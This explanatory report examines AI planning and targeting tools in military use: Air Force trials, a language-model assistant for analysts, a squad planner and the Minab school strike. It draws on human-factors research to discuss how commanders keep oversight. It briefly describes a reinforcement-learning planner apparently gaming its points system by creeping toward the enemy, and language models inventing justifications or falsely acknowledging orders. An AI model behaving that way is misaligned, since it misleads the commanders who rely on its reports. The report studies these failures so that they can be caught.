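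Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* counts six tools from six companies, while Henley also counts one from the Air Force's own programmers. Comparing the best of several tools with the average for people favours the tools, because the best one may have been lucky. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points, but the other tools' results would show whether a buyer could expect a similar gap.

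Ohlund told Breaking Defense why the professionals did surprisingly badly. Besides routine tasks such as planning an air strike, they had to protect a drifting Navy ship and investigate a strange electromagnetic signal. Most had trained only for operations in the air, and one had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had an hour, were deliberately put under pressure, and worked with unclassified stand-ins for the systems and data they knew. In July, by comparison, the software had made about as many errors as people did. The gap probably reflects the unfamiliar problems more than AI planning in general, though a real war would produce unfamiliar problems too.

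Both sides received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and spreadsheets on missiles, jammers and other equipment. People forgot or misremembered parts of it, unlike the best tools. But the company behind the most successful tool had first put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for the software. The 90 per cent saving apparently excludes this work. If the preparation took 16 hours (two people for a working day) and each plan saved 18 minutes, the tool would start to save time overall with the 54th plan. A staff that reuses the data for weeks would easily save time, but one whose data changes every day might not.

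Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take a little over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save 7 per cent of that time. The saving would be larger if this step were the slowest, but the process would still take at least as long as the other 12 steps.

Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. This doesn't show that the developers had solved July's problem with clouds, because the simulation did not fully include weather, and the organisers announced effects such as closed airfields manually. None of the six tools was ready for operational use, and a participating lieutenant, Ashley Nguyen, called some of their plans "about 80% solutions". Someone has to finish such plans, and the comparison of 19 minutes with one does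 not show how long that takes. It would be more useful to compare people working alone with people who use a tool, check its plan and correct it.

### Joining the tools together in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the functions from all three trials. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, a second ranked weapons for the job, and a third added supporting aircraft and other help. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia says his team used the tool to complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. This is one officer's account, and the team had also gained a week of practice. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis was still under way but that the early trend was towards much faster decisions.

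Errors accumulate when one tool works from another's output. If each of three tools in a chain is right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the final plan is right 91 per cent of the time. That falls to 73 per cent if each tool is right 90 per cent of the time, and to 34 per cent if each is right 70 per cent of the time, as the July 2025 tool was. A person who checks the result after each step can stop an error early, but checking takes up some of the time the tools save.

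Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) describes the latest trial with a public account, held in July 2026. The tools tested recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. The lead researcher, Elizabeth Frost, says that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention. Software measured every run with and without the tools, but the article gives no figures for speed or errors. Ohlund wants future trials to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those would be more realistic, but judges would find it harder to agree on which plans are valid.

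### A language-model assistant for image analysts

Most military networks that hold secret documents have no internet connection, so a language model has to run on local computers. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built such an assistant for analysts in the Brazilian Air Force, who identify radars and command posts in aerial photographs. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the 20 passages in the manuals that are closest in meaning. A second model compares each passage with the question in more detail, and at most five go to the language model, which writes an answer with references to the manuals. The analyst can look up these references and remains responsible for the conclusion.

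Four analysts took a ten-question test with the manual at hand, and the assistant took the same test.

| | Correct answers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26 min |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42 min |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23 min |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15 min |
| Assistant, answers only | 8 | 7.1 min |
| Assistant, answers with reasons | 8 | 20.3 min |

The assistant matched only the lowest of the four human scores, though Dantas and colleagues write that it matched the human score. Its speed also depends on leaving out the reasons for its answers. Analysts need those reasons to check an answer, but when the assistant gave them, it took longer than the fastest analyst, who got the same score. A smaller model answered all ten questions in half a minute and got seven right, but only five when it had to justify its answers.

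The models were small, already old by 2026, and ran on a laptop, so newer models and better hardware would probably improve speed and accuracy. More importantly, no analyst has yet used the assistant in a test. Four analysts wrote a target report by hand and rated the task's mental demand at 6 out of 7. The researchers plan to have them repeat the task with the assistant, which would show whether it still saves work when the analysts have to check its answers.

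### A planning tool for squads

Most planning software serves large headquarters, but a sergeant or lieutenant may have only a few hours to plan and no staff. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute for such leaders. The prototype takes a plan from TAK, the Army's digital map, and can simulate the plan in three dimensions or search for a better one.

The simulation covered a single squad of about ten soldiers following their leader's route through a model of a training village in California. A leader could use it to estimate how long a movement will take and at what range shooting might start. But the simulated soldiers can't take cover in buildings, call for artillery or send someone ahead to scout, so the simulation's casualty estimates deserve little trust.

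The search for better plans failed. It used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually comes to favor those that earn points. Corbett limited training to six hours on a computer costing about $5,000 and tried five variants. All finished in under four hours, but none learned to destroy the enemy squad with acceptable losses. In four of the five, the software's own squad killed nobody.

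Corbett thinks the software settled too early on a mediocre solution, and the points system may be why. Destroying an enemy squad of ten earned 5 points plus 0.45 for each soldier, or 9.5 in all, and ended the attempt. Moving closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points per decision, which could add up to 10 points over the 5,000 steps allowed. Three variants averaged about 8 points with no kills or losses, so the software may have learned to creep towards the enemy without attacking. A leader who saw only the high score would take this for a good plan.

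The next version would start from the leader's own plan instead of random movements, and look for improvements to it. At the river, the commander would supply the idea by sketching the crossing at the ford, and the software would repeatedly test other start times, routes and positions for the diversion. Corbett has not yet tested this method, or whether leaders plan faster with the tool.

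## How the commander stays informed and able to intervene

When an AI assistant plans a crossing or moves trucks, the commander has to notice if it goes wrong and be able to take over. People tend to get worse at this as machines do more of the work. Seeing the assistant's reasoning and uncertainty can help. In one experiment, this information raised the share of bad plans that people rejected from 55 to 81 per cent. In another, one extra detail cancelled the benefit of an explanation.

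### How people lose track of work they hand over

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how engineers in industrial plants automated whatever they could and left the operators to watch the machine and take over when something unusual happened. Both jobs are hard for someone who no longer does the work regularly.

Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

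Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Suppose the assistant at the river has planned for the trucks to reach the ford at 0425, with three short halts on the way. Each time the trucks fall behind, it cancels a halt, and the screen still shows 0425. The commander learns of the delay only when no halts are left to cancel. This is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The display could show the spare time next to the arrival time, as in "0425, 2 min spare".

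People who run a process themselves remember what they have predicted and decided, as well as the latest readings. This knowledge takes time to build up. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A commander who planned the trucks' route already knows why the main road was a bad idea and what to do if the forest track is blocked, but one who approved the assistant's route after a glance has to work this out while the trucks wait.

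In a 1995 study, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, software that applies rules drawn from human expertise. After the system failed, they took longer to decide, and this delay was associated with poor situation awareness. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people had been passively receiving answers instead of working on the problem. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a similar result for route planning. People performed better when software proposed the path than when they chose it themselves, but they were significantly less aware of the situation.

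Operators also lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring an automated process may have lost the skill to run it by hand. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Armies may face the same problem in a few years, when the officers checking an AI assistant's plans for river crossings have never planned one without it.

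### How much worse people do when automation fails

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2014 study that pooled 18 experiments comparing more automation with less. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and made people worse at taking over after a failure. Psychologists call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

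The harm seemed most likely when automation chose actions rather than only analysing information. For the commander at the river, the software would be choosing an action if it recommended using the ford instead of just forecasting when the ford will close.

The pooled result is an average, and some of the experiments found no harm. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. A headquarters is more complex than most laboratory tasks.

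Griffiths and colleagues ran a new test with 204 students, who controlled simulated air traffic in three half-hour sessions. Half had software that detected aircraft on course to come too close and moved one of them to a safe height. For the other half, the software only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students had to judge which pairs needed action. Both versions missed 6 of the 30 conflicts.

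Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts it missed, though the number they resolved did not differ significantly. A 12-second delay matters when two aircraft are on a collision course, but hardly matters when a battalion has half an hour to spare. But these students met a failure about every 15 minutes, which gave them good reason to stay alert. A commander whose assistant fails once a week would probably take longer to notice a failure.

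The students also rated their own workload and fatigue on a ten-point scale every three minutes. For each point that workload rose above a student's own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.40. If this holds for commanders, they are least able to catch an assistant's mistakes when they most need its help. However, an earlier experiment by the same team had found no effect of workload, and the new one did not reproduce the earlier findings on fatigue and trust. The evidence is too inconsistent to justify building a display that adjusts to such ratings.

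### What the assistant is doing, why, and what it expects

One way to keep people aware is to show them more of what the assistant is doing, why, and how sure it is. Researchers call the degree to which an interface shows this its transparency. The best-known military model of transparency is in the US Army report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). It has three levels, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 shows the assistant's goal, current state and proposed action. Level 2 shows its reasons and the limits it took into account. Level 3 shows the outcome it expects, how likely that outcome is, and what it is unsure about.

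Suppose it is five past four at the river, and the ford will close at five. The trucks need half an hour to cross. The assistant recommends a route to the ford:

```
1  Plan      Trucks take the forest track: leave 0410, reach ford 0425
2  Reasons   Main road is 10 min faster, but the tanks can see it
             Track is hidden and wide enough for trucks
3  Outcome   All across by 0455, 5 min before the ford closes
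   Unsure    Nobody has driven the track since the rain
             If it is soft: reach ford 0440, too late to cross
```

With only the first line, the commander can accept the route or object on instinct. With the reasons, the commander can check the plan against other knowledge. For example, if the diversion at the bridge will cover the main road with smoke, the tanks won't see the trucks there, and the commander can tell the assistant to ignore the tanks and plan again. The last two lines show that the plan depends on the state of the track, so the commander can send someone to check it or choose the road to be safe.

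Not every decision needs all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough. A later version of the model, set out in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), adds communication from the human to the assistant, including the human's goals and reasons. The assistant has no information about the smoke at the bridge, for example, unless the commander provides it.

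The levels can be shown with graphics instead of text. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) collects examples. In one, a map uses dark shading for ground a drone has covered, light shading for ground it has yet to cover, and no shading for ground it can't reach on its remaining battery. An officer can see the plan's limits without reading anything.

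### Experiments with the three levels

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had college students direct unmanned vehicles in a simulated defence of a military base. Each student did eight missions with each of three versions of the display. For each mission, an assistant recommended one plan and offered a second. In three of the eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

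DST Group, the Australian defence research agency, gives the results in a review of such experiments:

| What the display showed | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The reasons helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding the uncertainty made almost no difference to how often people accepted good plans, but they rejected far more of the bad ones. Neither response time nor workload increased.

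When the screen showed only the plan, people made the right choice in about 68 per cent of missions. They would have got 62.5 per cent right by accepting every recommendation, so their judgement added little. When the screen showed all three levels, they were right in about 86 per cent.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found that people performed best with the most information, but this time they took significantly longer to respond. DST Group noted that an early account, from 2016, did not report whether the differences in how often people accepted good plans were statistically significant. The extra time is probably worth taking to choose between a bridge and a ford, but not when an air defence officer has only seconds to act.

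More information did not always help. In another series of experiments, software called RoboLeader advised people guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages. It suggested six route changes in each scenario, four of them correct. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and the age of the report, such as "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

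People who saw only the reason accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose better routes than those who saw no reason, without a higher workload. But people who also saw the age of the report did about as badly as those who saw no reason, and they trusted RoboLeader more than people who saw only the reason did. The 2018 paper suggests that the age was ambiguous. Fog reported an hour ago could have cleared or spread. Displays should still show the age of a report, but they should also explain what it implies, for example "fog reported 1 hour ago, may have cleared".

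Showing predictions has also had mixed results. In an experiment with a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad, people understood the robot's reasoning better when the display also showed predictions of what would happen next. Showing how uncertain those predictions were brought no further benefit. In a route-planning experiment that DST Group reviewed, people used less fuel when the software explained its choices, but they saved less when it also showed predictions.

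van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, just over half of them military. Transparency mostly improved awareness and performance when people responded to an assistant's proposals or supervised it and stepped in when necessary. Only two experiments found a higher workload. The results were less clear when people only monitored a machine and had no way to intervene. In 12 of the 17 experiments the participants were not experts in the task, and some samples were as small as 10.

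Some of the most relevant evidence comes from licensed nuclear control room operators, because they were professionals doing their own job. They responded to problems faster and with less effort when information about the automation appeared next to the equipment it controlled. They noticed fewer deviations in the process when a single system ran the whole plant and reported its activities on separate displays, which may have drawn their attention from the plant to the automation. At the river, these findings would favour putting the assistant's reasons on the map, beside the track and the ford, instead of in a separate window.

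### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its silence, without enough checking. A commander might send the trucks down a blocked track because the assistant recommended it, or assume that the tanks are still at the bridge because no alert has appeared. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that stress may affect such biases, and that whole organisations can come to rely too heavily on decision software because it seems easy to use.

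People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a machine that is right. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be there during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge linked this to how important skill was to the operators, who needed to know that they could take over. An officer may have equally understandable reasons for ignoring an accurate warning about the ford, and lose the trucks as a result.

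A single score can't distinguish between these errors. Suppose two officers each receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 90 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Bad advice rejected | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Right decisions | 90 | 90 |

Researchers should report how people respond to good advice separately from how they respond to bad advice, because overall accuracy can be the same for people with opposite problems. For example, if 90 of an assistant's 100 recommendations are good, an officer who accepts all of them is right 90 per cent of the time. So is an officer who rejects all ten bad recommendations but also rejects ten good ones. The first officer needs to check the assistant more, and the second needs to trust it more.

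How much people say they trust the assistant does not reliably indicate how well they perform with it. Trust rose along with performance in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, but in the RoboLeader experiment, the people who reported more trust made worse decisions.

Whether a human check is worth having depends partly on how many of the plans are bad. With the best version of Mercado and colleagues' display, people rejected 81 per cent of bad plans, but also 11 per cent of good ones. If accepting a bad plan does as much harm as rejecting a good one, checking at these rates is better than accepting every plan only if more than about 12 per cent of the plans are bad. With only the plan on the screen, more than 30 per cent would have to be bad.

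In war, accepting a bad plan and rejecting a good one seldom do equal harm. If accepting a bad plan is ten times as harmful, checking with the best display is worthwhile once about 1.3 per cent of plans are bad. These figures are rough, because people would probably reject fewer plans from a more accurate assistant. Even so, they mean that having a human approve each plan doesn't automatically improve decisions.

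### Whether explanations make people trust too much

Critics object that an explanation makes advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. This concern is serious with large language models, which write fluent reasons for almost anything. CSET warns that these models can present wrong information confidently, invent justifications, and make users more likely to accept mistaken recommendations.

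In contrast, Mercado and colleagues found that explanations helped people reject bad plans. The results may differ because participants in that experiment separately received the intelligence or commander's intent that made the recommended plans wrong. Once they could see the assistant's reasons, they could notice what it had left out. The commander who knows about the smoke at the bridge is in the same position.

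The explanation is much less useful if the commander has nothing to compare it with. Suppose the assistant misreads a map and says the track is paved. If nobody at headquarters has seen the track, the explanation only makes the mistake more convincing. AI confidence scores failed to improve decisions for a similar reason in the experiment reviewed in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*.

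The reasons a language model gives for a recommendation may have little to do with how it arrived at that recommendation. They are safer to rely on if each one links to a source outside the model. "Ford closes at 0500" could link to the measurement an engineer took at 0400, and "track is paved" would need a photograph or survey. An invented reason would then have no source to link to. A model can still misreport a real source, so someone has to read the most important ones.

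The objection is therefore right about some explanations, but it doesn't justify hiding all of them. Without any reasons, people would be back in the situation shown in the first row of the table, where they accepted nearly half of the bad plans. Designers can check whether the objection applies to their explanation by running a test with deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many people accept them with and without the explanation. If more people accept them with it, designers need to change or remove the explanation.

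### Choosing before seeing the advice

An interface could hide the assistant's recommendation until the commander has made a choice. The commander would then have to think about the ground and the enemy, and would look more closely if the assistant disagreed. This would counter the passive processing that seems to make commanders lose awareness of the situation.

Forming an opinion on each recommendation also takes time. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. If an assistant makes 40 recommendations an hour and the commander takes two minutes to form an opinion on each, that alone would take 80 minutes. The method suits a few large decisions, such as whether to bridge or ford a river, but not every movement of a truck.

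People may also dislike choosing first. Cha and colleagues describe four ways to plan a robot's path while balancing speed, stealth and safety. In one, users drew their own route, and the software showed how it compared with the best and worst possible routes. In a preference study, users found this method the least appealing of the four and the hardest to use. But preferences are weak evidence of performance, and none of the military experiments above measured whether choosing first helps people catch bad advice.

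### Showing a rival plan

A second plan reminds the commander that there is a choice. Mercado and colleagues showed two plans in every version of their display, so we can't tell from their results how much the second one helped. A second RoboLeader experiment provides a little more evidence. People had information about both the old route and the new one, and the explanations no longer helped in the same way. When the software gave its reasons, people who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than the others. The paper suggests that the ambiguous age of the reports may have contributed here too. A display with both rival plans and explanations therefore needs its own test, because combining the two may not combine their benefits.

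The rival plan also has to rest on different assumptions. Two routes to the ford both fail if the water rises faster than expected, so comparing them wouldn't lead a commander to question the ford itself. An attack over the bridge doesn't depend on the water. It is most useful to show the bridge plan with the condition that would make it the better choice, such as "choose the bridge if the tanks have left", so the commander knows to ask the scouts whether the tanks are still there.

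### Practising with failures

An officer who has never seen an assistant fail can't know what failure looks like, and ordinary exercises may not provide the experience. If an assistant is right 97 per cent of the time, an officer who receives ten recommendations has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. The officer would need to receive 99 recommendations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Trainers therefore have to plant mistakes in exercises.

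Commanders should practise handling the assistant's failures in a simulator. Bainbridge warned against making the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because people would stop trusting it. Trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. An officer might practise tracing a recommendation back to its reports, or planning the next hour without the assistant. The second exercise also maintains the officer's planning skills.

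In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, feedback taught people to adjust for an AI's overconfidence. The result gives some support for this kind of practice, but the participants did not have to take over a task after a failure.

CSET recommends thorough training for everyone who operates such software, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations. It also recommends that units recertify regularly and record both the software's flaws and the users' mistakes. Later exercises could recreate failures from those records. Bainbridge argued that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in. If so, buying a more accurate assistant would be a poor reason for an army to cut its training budget.

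### Planning the handover

People take over badly when they have to do so suddenly. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, the software gave no sign that it had missed a conflict, so the results don't show how much a warning would have helped. Often an assistant can give one. Suppose that a fallen tree blocks the track at 0415 and splits the trucks into two groups. The assistant is not allowed to decide whether to cross without the second group, and the first will reach the ford in ten minutes:

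```
0415  TRUCKS: your decision needed by 0430
Now           18 trucks past a fallen tree, 6 behind it
Tried         Side track, too soft for trucks
Choice        Cross with 18, or wait for the other 6
If no reply   Trucks stop under cover at the ford
```

Fifteen minutes is about the least time Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves to get a feel for a whole plant. The commander's task is smaller because the message contains only one question and lists what the assistant has already tried. It also gives a deadline for the answer, so a commander who is busy at the bridge can judge how long it can wait.

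The last line matters if the commander doesn't reply. Trucks can stop and wait, although the battalion may lose its chance to cross. Similarly, Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the straightforward solution for plants where stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so someone or something has to keep it stable during the handover. Crews can gain a few minutes by using responses they have practised until they are automatic.

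Some failures leave only seconds to respond, and no display can prepare a commander to take over that quickly. Bainbridge thought a system with such failures needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

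## What a commander cannot see or do through a limited interface

The message about the fallen tree gives the commander at the river two choices: cross with 18 trucks or wait for the other six. The six trucks could also drive five minutes back and five along the main road, and reach the ford at 0425 with the rest. The assistant has ruled out the main road because the tank crews can see it. The commander knows that smoke is about to cover the road, but the screen has only two buttons. A limited interface like this one shows only part of what the machine holds or accepts only a fixed set of replies. Better design can remove many such limits, but it can't give a commander more time or supply a fact that never reached the software. A missing fact seems to have contributed to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

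### Plans that drop off the list

Ranking can hide a plan that would be best if the aim changed. In an invented example, an assistant scores four plans from 0 to 10 for speed and for the safety of the battalion's own troops. The order is to take the road junction quickly, so speed counts for 70 per cent of the total. The screen shows only the two plans with the highest totals.

| Plan | Speed | Safety | Total if speed counts 70% | Total if safety counts 70% |
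|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, all trucks | 8 | 6 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Storm the bridge | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Ford, 18 trucks | 7 | 5 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Floating bridge at dusk | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

Then brigade headquarters radios that the junction can wait until the next morning. If safety now counts for 70 per cent, the best plan is to wait for engineers to build a floating bridge. That plan came last under the old weights, so it isn't on the screen. Rejecting both visible plans doesn't help much, because the commander can't tell the assistant why. The assistant offers its third choice, the ford with 18 trucks, and the commander may conclude that every plan is risky.

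This is easy to fix. The floating bridge scores highest whenever speed gets less than a third of the weight, and the display could show this in one line under the two leading plans. A slider for the weights would let the commander enter the new aim directly. But neither would reveal a plan that the software never generated, or help with an aim it doesn't score, such as keeping the existing bridge intact for the brigade's tanks.

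### Where an error disappears

An interface can also leave out facts, and a commander who can reply only in limited ways may then be unable to recover them. The following night, the assistant recommends a back road for the battalion's 12-tonne fuel trucks. The road crosses a stream on a small wooden bridge with a cracked beam.

| Step | What happens | Who can still find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Database gives the bridge's limit as 20 tonnes, from a survey seven years ago; an engineer's note about the beam is in another system | Anyone who reads the survey date and wonders, or knows of the note |
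| Check | Trucks weigh less than the limit, so the bridge passes | Anyone who opens the check |
| Summary | "Back road suitable for trucks" | A commander who opens the details |
| Ranking | Main road takes 20 minutes longer and drops off the screen | The same, but with nothing to compare |
| Reply | Commander has doubts about the bridge, but can only approve or reject | Only the commander, who approves |
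| Log | "Route approved by commander, 2210" | Nobody who relies on the log |
| Next plan | Ambulances get the same road, now marked "confirmed" | Nobody who relies on the mark |

The commander cannot see the error because the assistant's summary omits the age of the bridge survey, which was the only warning sign the assistant had. Once the commander replies, nobody else can see it either, because an approval looks the same in the log whether the commander sent someone to inspect the bridge or glanced at the screen between radio calls. The second problem is probably worse, because the old survey at least recorded what someone had measured, while the word "confirmed" records an inspection that never took place.

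A button marked "hold until checked" would have let the commander record a doubt about the bridge. The log would then show it as an open question, and the ambulance planners would see it too.

### Menus, sketches and conversation

Engineers measure how much information a reply can carry in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely answers. An approve or reject button carries at most one bit, and a menu with eight items carries at most three. A route drawn through five points on a 100-by-100 grid carries about 66 bits. If a commander approves 97 of every 100 recommendations, each approval carries only 0.04 bits, so someone reading the log learns almost nothing from an approval.

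An interface's usefulness depends on whether the commander can express what needs to be said, rather than on how much information a reply can carry. A one-bit "stop" may be the most valuable reply a commander sends in an operation.

| What the commander wants to say | Menu | Sketch on the map | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the route around this farm | Only if the menu lists such a route | Fast and exact | Slower, and "around" is vague |
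| Speed matters less now | Easy with a slider | Hardly possible | Easy |
| Families are sheltering in the barn by the ford | Only if there is a category for it | Shows the place but not the reason | Easy |
| Wait until a scout has checked the bridge | Easy with a "hold" button | Hardly possible | Easy |

Menus suit urgent and routine replies because tired people can learn where the buttons are and engineers can test what each one does. But the closest menu item may not be quite what the commander means, and the choice won't show the difference.

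Conversation can carry almost anything, so the main danger is that the software misunderstands or, worse, agrees and does nothing. A language model may answer "Understood, civilians are in the barn" even if the planning software behind it has no place to store that fact. Soldiers guard against misunderstandings by having subordinates repeat an order in their own words. An interface can go further and show what the words changed:

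```
You said      Families are in the barn by the ford
Understood    Civilians at the barn, number unknown
Changed       No artillery within 500 m of the barn
Not changed   Trucks still pass the barn at 0425
```

The last line is the most useful one, because it tells the commander what still needs attention.

Talking and drawing work better together. The commander can circle the farm to show the place, then say "keep the trucks off this, the yard is mined" to give the order and the reason. Palantir's Maven already combines several forms of input. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping. Palantir's published demonstrations show an analyst asking an assistant questions in ordinary language, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington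 research centre.

Conversation also helps with hidden information, because a commander can ask which routes the assistant rejected and why. But the commander has to suspect that something is missing, and the assistant can search only the systems it is connected to. If the commander asked whether any information contradicted the choice of the back road, the assistant would truthfully report that it had found none, because the engineer's note is not in any of those systems.

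### Why showing everything doesn't help

Showing a commander every option, so that none is hidden, can produce more than anyone has time to check. In the second DASH trial, one tool produced roughly 6,000 solutions in an hour. At 30 seconds each, checking them all would take 50 hours, and even the 300 or so for a single problem would take two and a half hours. Raw data would take far longer to review. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

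A commander rarely needs the best of 300 plans. If 70 per cent are valid and a 30-second check reliably identifies the bad ones, an officer opening plans at random will find a valid one in 43 seconds on average. In under 15 minutes the officer can check 29 plans, which gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one from the best tenth. Hiding most of the plans therefore does little harm, provided the software doesn't hide a whole type of plan.

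Random checks are almost useless for finding one particular fact. If only one of 6,000 reports records that the bridge has a cracked beam, an officer who reads 60 reports at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. A display can safely show a small sample of similar plans, but it has to search all the reports for anything that contradicts the plan it recommends.

The case for a narrow display is strong. Before Maven, staff worked with eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the programme, said people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People who spend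 the night copying coordinates between screens also miss things, and an officer with fifty windows open may be less likely to notice a school than one with a single clear map.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, but its figures are about speed and staffing. It gives no rate of wrong targets before or after Maven, so the figures don't show whether a team of 20 that can match the output of 2,000 makes more mistakes or fewer.

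### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

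The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. The school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Yet the data that the Defense Intelligence Agency passed to Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, still labelled the building a military target. Officials and other sources gave Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) similar accounts of outdated or mistaken intelligence.

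An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays this account from the Los Angeles Times and adds that the images used for the strike were reportedly seven years old. Amnesty International (2026) published a newer image, taken on 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, that shows the walled-off school with people standing in front of it.

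Accounts differ on AI's role in the Minab school strike. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI to Bloomberg. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was running Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

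Bloomberg's and Semafor's accounts may both be right. Some people could have left the record out of date, and others could then have relied too heavily on software that used it. The Pentagon's report might settle the question. Bloomberg reported in October that it had been almost finished for months, but that the Pentagon would not release it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. It was still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek.

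A UN fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and had not been hit by a stray missile or by damage from the base next door. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that the report is not legally binding and that the White House and the State Department rejected it. According to Crust News, the mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and considered the failure to update the database worse than negligence.

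### What the operators saw

The public knows very little about what the people who planned and approved the strike saw. Defense Intelligence Agency data labelled the building a military target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials have said Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons during the campaign. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a yellow box marks each object the software has detected. A user selects a target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen.

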